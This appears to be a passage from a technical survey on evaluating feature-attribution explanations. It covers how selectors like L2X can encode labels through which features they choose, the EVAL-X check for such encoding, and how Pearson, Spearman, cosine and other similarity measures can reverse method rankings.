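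The choice of features can even convey the whole prediction. In the OR example, the selector could compute the label, then choose X1 when the label is 1 and X2 when it is 0. The predictor would be right every time without reading either feature's value. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one per row.

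L2X was designed to choose the features that carry the most information about the label. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that its choices can be interpreted this way only if the predictor outputs the label's true probabilities for the values it is given. A predictor that reads a code does not meet this condition.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on rows with each feature hidden at random with probability one half. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information, so EVAL-X must learn from the visible values. In the OR example, it could determine the label from X1 = 1, but not from X1 = 0 or X2 = 0 alone. Its accuracy would be 75%, the same as always answering 1, compared with 100% for the predictor that uses the code. Training a new predictor on the selected features would not expose the problem, because it could learn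 the code too.

The tests used images of handwritten digits and three datasets like those in the L2X and INVASE studies, each with 11 standard normal features. In these three datasets, the sign of the feature X11 determines which of two groups of features sets the label's probability. The table shows results for the first of the three and for the digits.

| Method | Switch selected | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X | Digits: own predictor | Digits: EVAL-X |
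|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 67.1% | 68.4% | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On the digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor was right 96% of the time. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was about as accurate as always guessing the most common digit. The tuning encouraged this result. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image. This rule favours settings in which the choice of pixel can encode the digit.

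EVAL-X was much less sensitive to a missing switch. L2X failed to select the switch in three-quarters of the rows, yet its accuracy with EVAL-X was slightly higher than with its own predictor and almost equal to REAL-X's. The omission was obvious only because the designers knew the switch was there and could count how often each method selected it.

REAL-X is the researchers' own method. Its selector is trained with a predictor that learns from inputs with randomly hidden features, as EVAL-X does, so REAL-X is partly trained to score well on EVAL-X. Its perfect record on the switch is stronger evidence because that count does not depend on EVAL-X. The tradeoff was a higher share of irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

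EVAL-X can also miss a code made of informative features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested this on film reviews. Its explanations were words chosen for their statistical association with the label a model had predicted, without any further use of the model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, too high to flag the words as a code. EVAL-X checks only whether the words are informative about the label, which they are, but they don't show how the model reached its prediction.

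### How the similarity measure changes the ranking

Even with an agreed answer for each row, the designer has to decide how to measure how close an explanation comes to it. Suppose the correct scores are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), explanation A gives (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), and explanation B gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.79 | A |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
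| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.97 | B |
| Overlap | 0.85 | 0.90 | B |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.14 | B |

A has the right order but makes the features look almost equally important. B gives the top feature exactly the right score but swaps the other two. Spearman correlation compares only the order, and Pearson correlation ignores stretching or shifting of the scores as a whole, so neither penalizes A. Akhavan Rahnama suggests that rank-based measures may suit tables better, because users usually see the features sorted by score. This is reasonable if users want to know the main reasons for a decision, but not if they want to know how much each one mattered.

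Such reversals also occur in published results. On the bird silhouettes, LIME was the worst of six methods by overlap and the best by both other measures. In Liu and colleagues' test with correlated features, L2X's scores had no correlation with the exact Shapley values (−0.01), but it came second of seven methods on infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of noisy changes to the input.

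Some reversals in ranking between metrics are too small to matter. On Katakam's linear task, AGOP-IxG had a higher Spearman correlation than LIME (0.707 vs. 0.696), but LIME selected more of the correct top features (91.5% vs. 89.5%). With only four repetitions, both differences are smaller than their standard errors.

A measure's value can also be hard to interpret without knowing its maximum. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a correct score of zero. An explanation that ranks the five planted features perfectly but gives the other 15 slightly different scores can reach a Spearman correlation of only 0.76, because it orders the tied features arbitrarily. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is therefore close to the practical limit.
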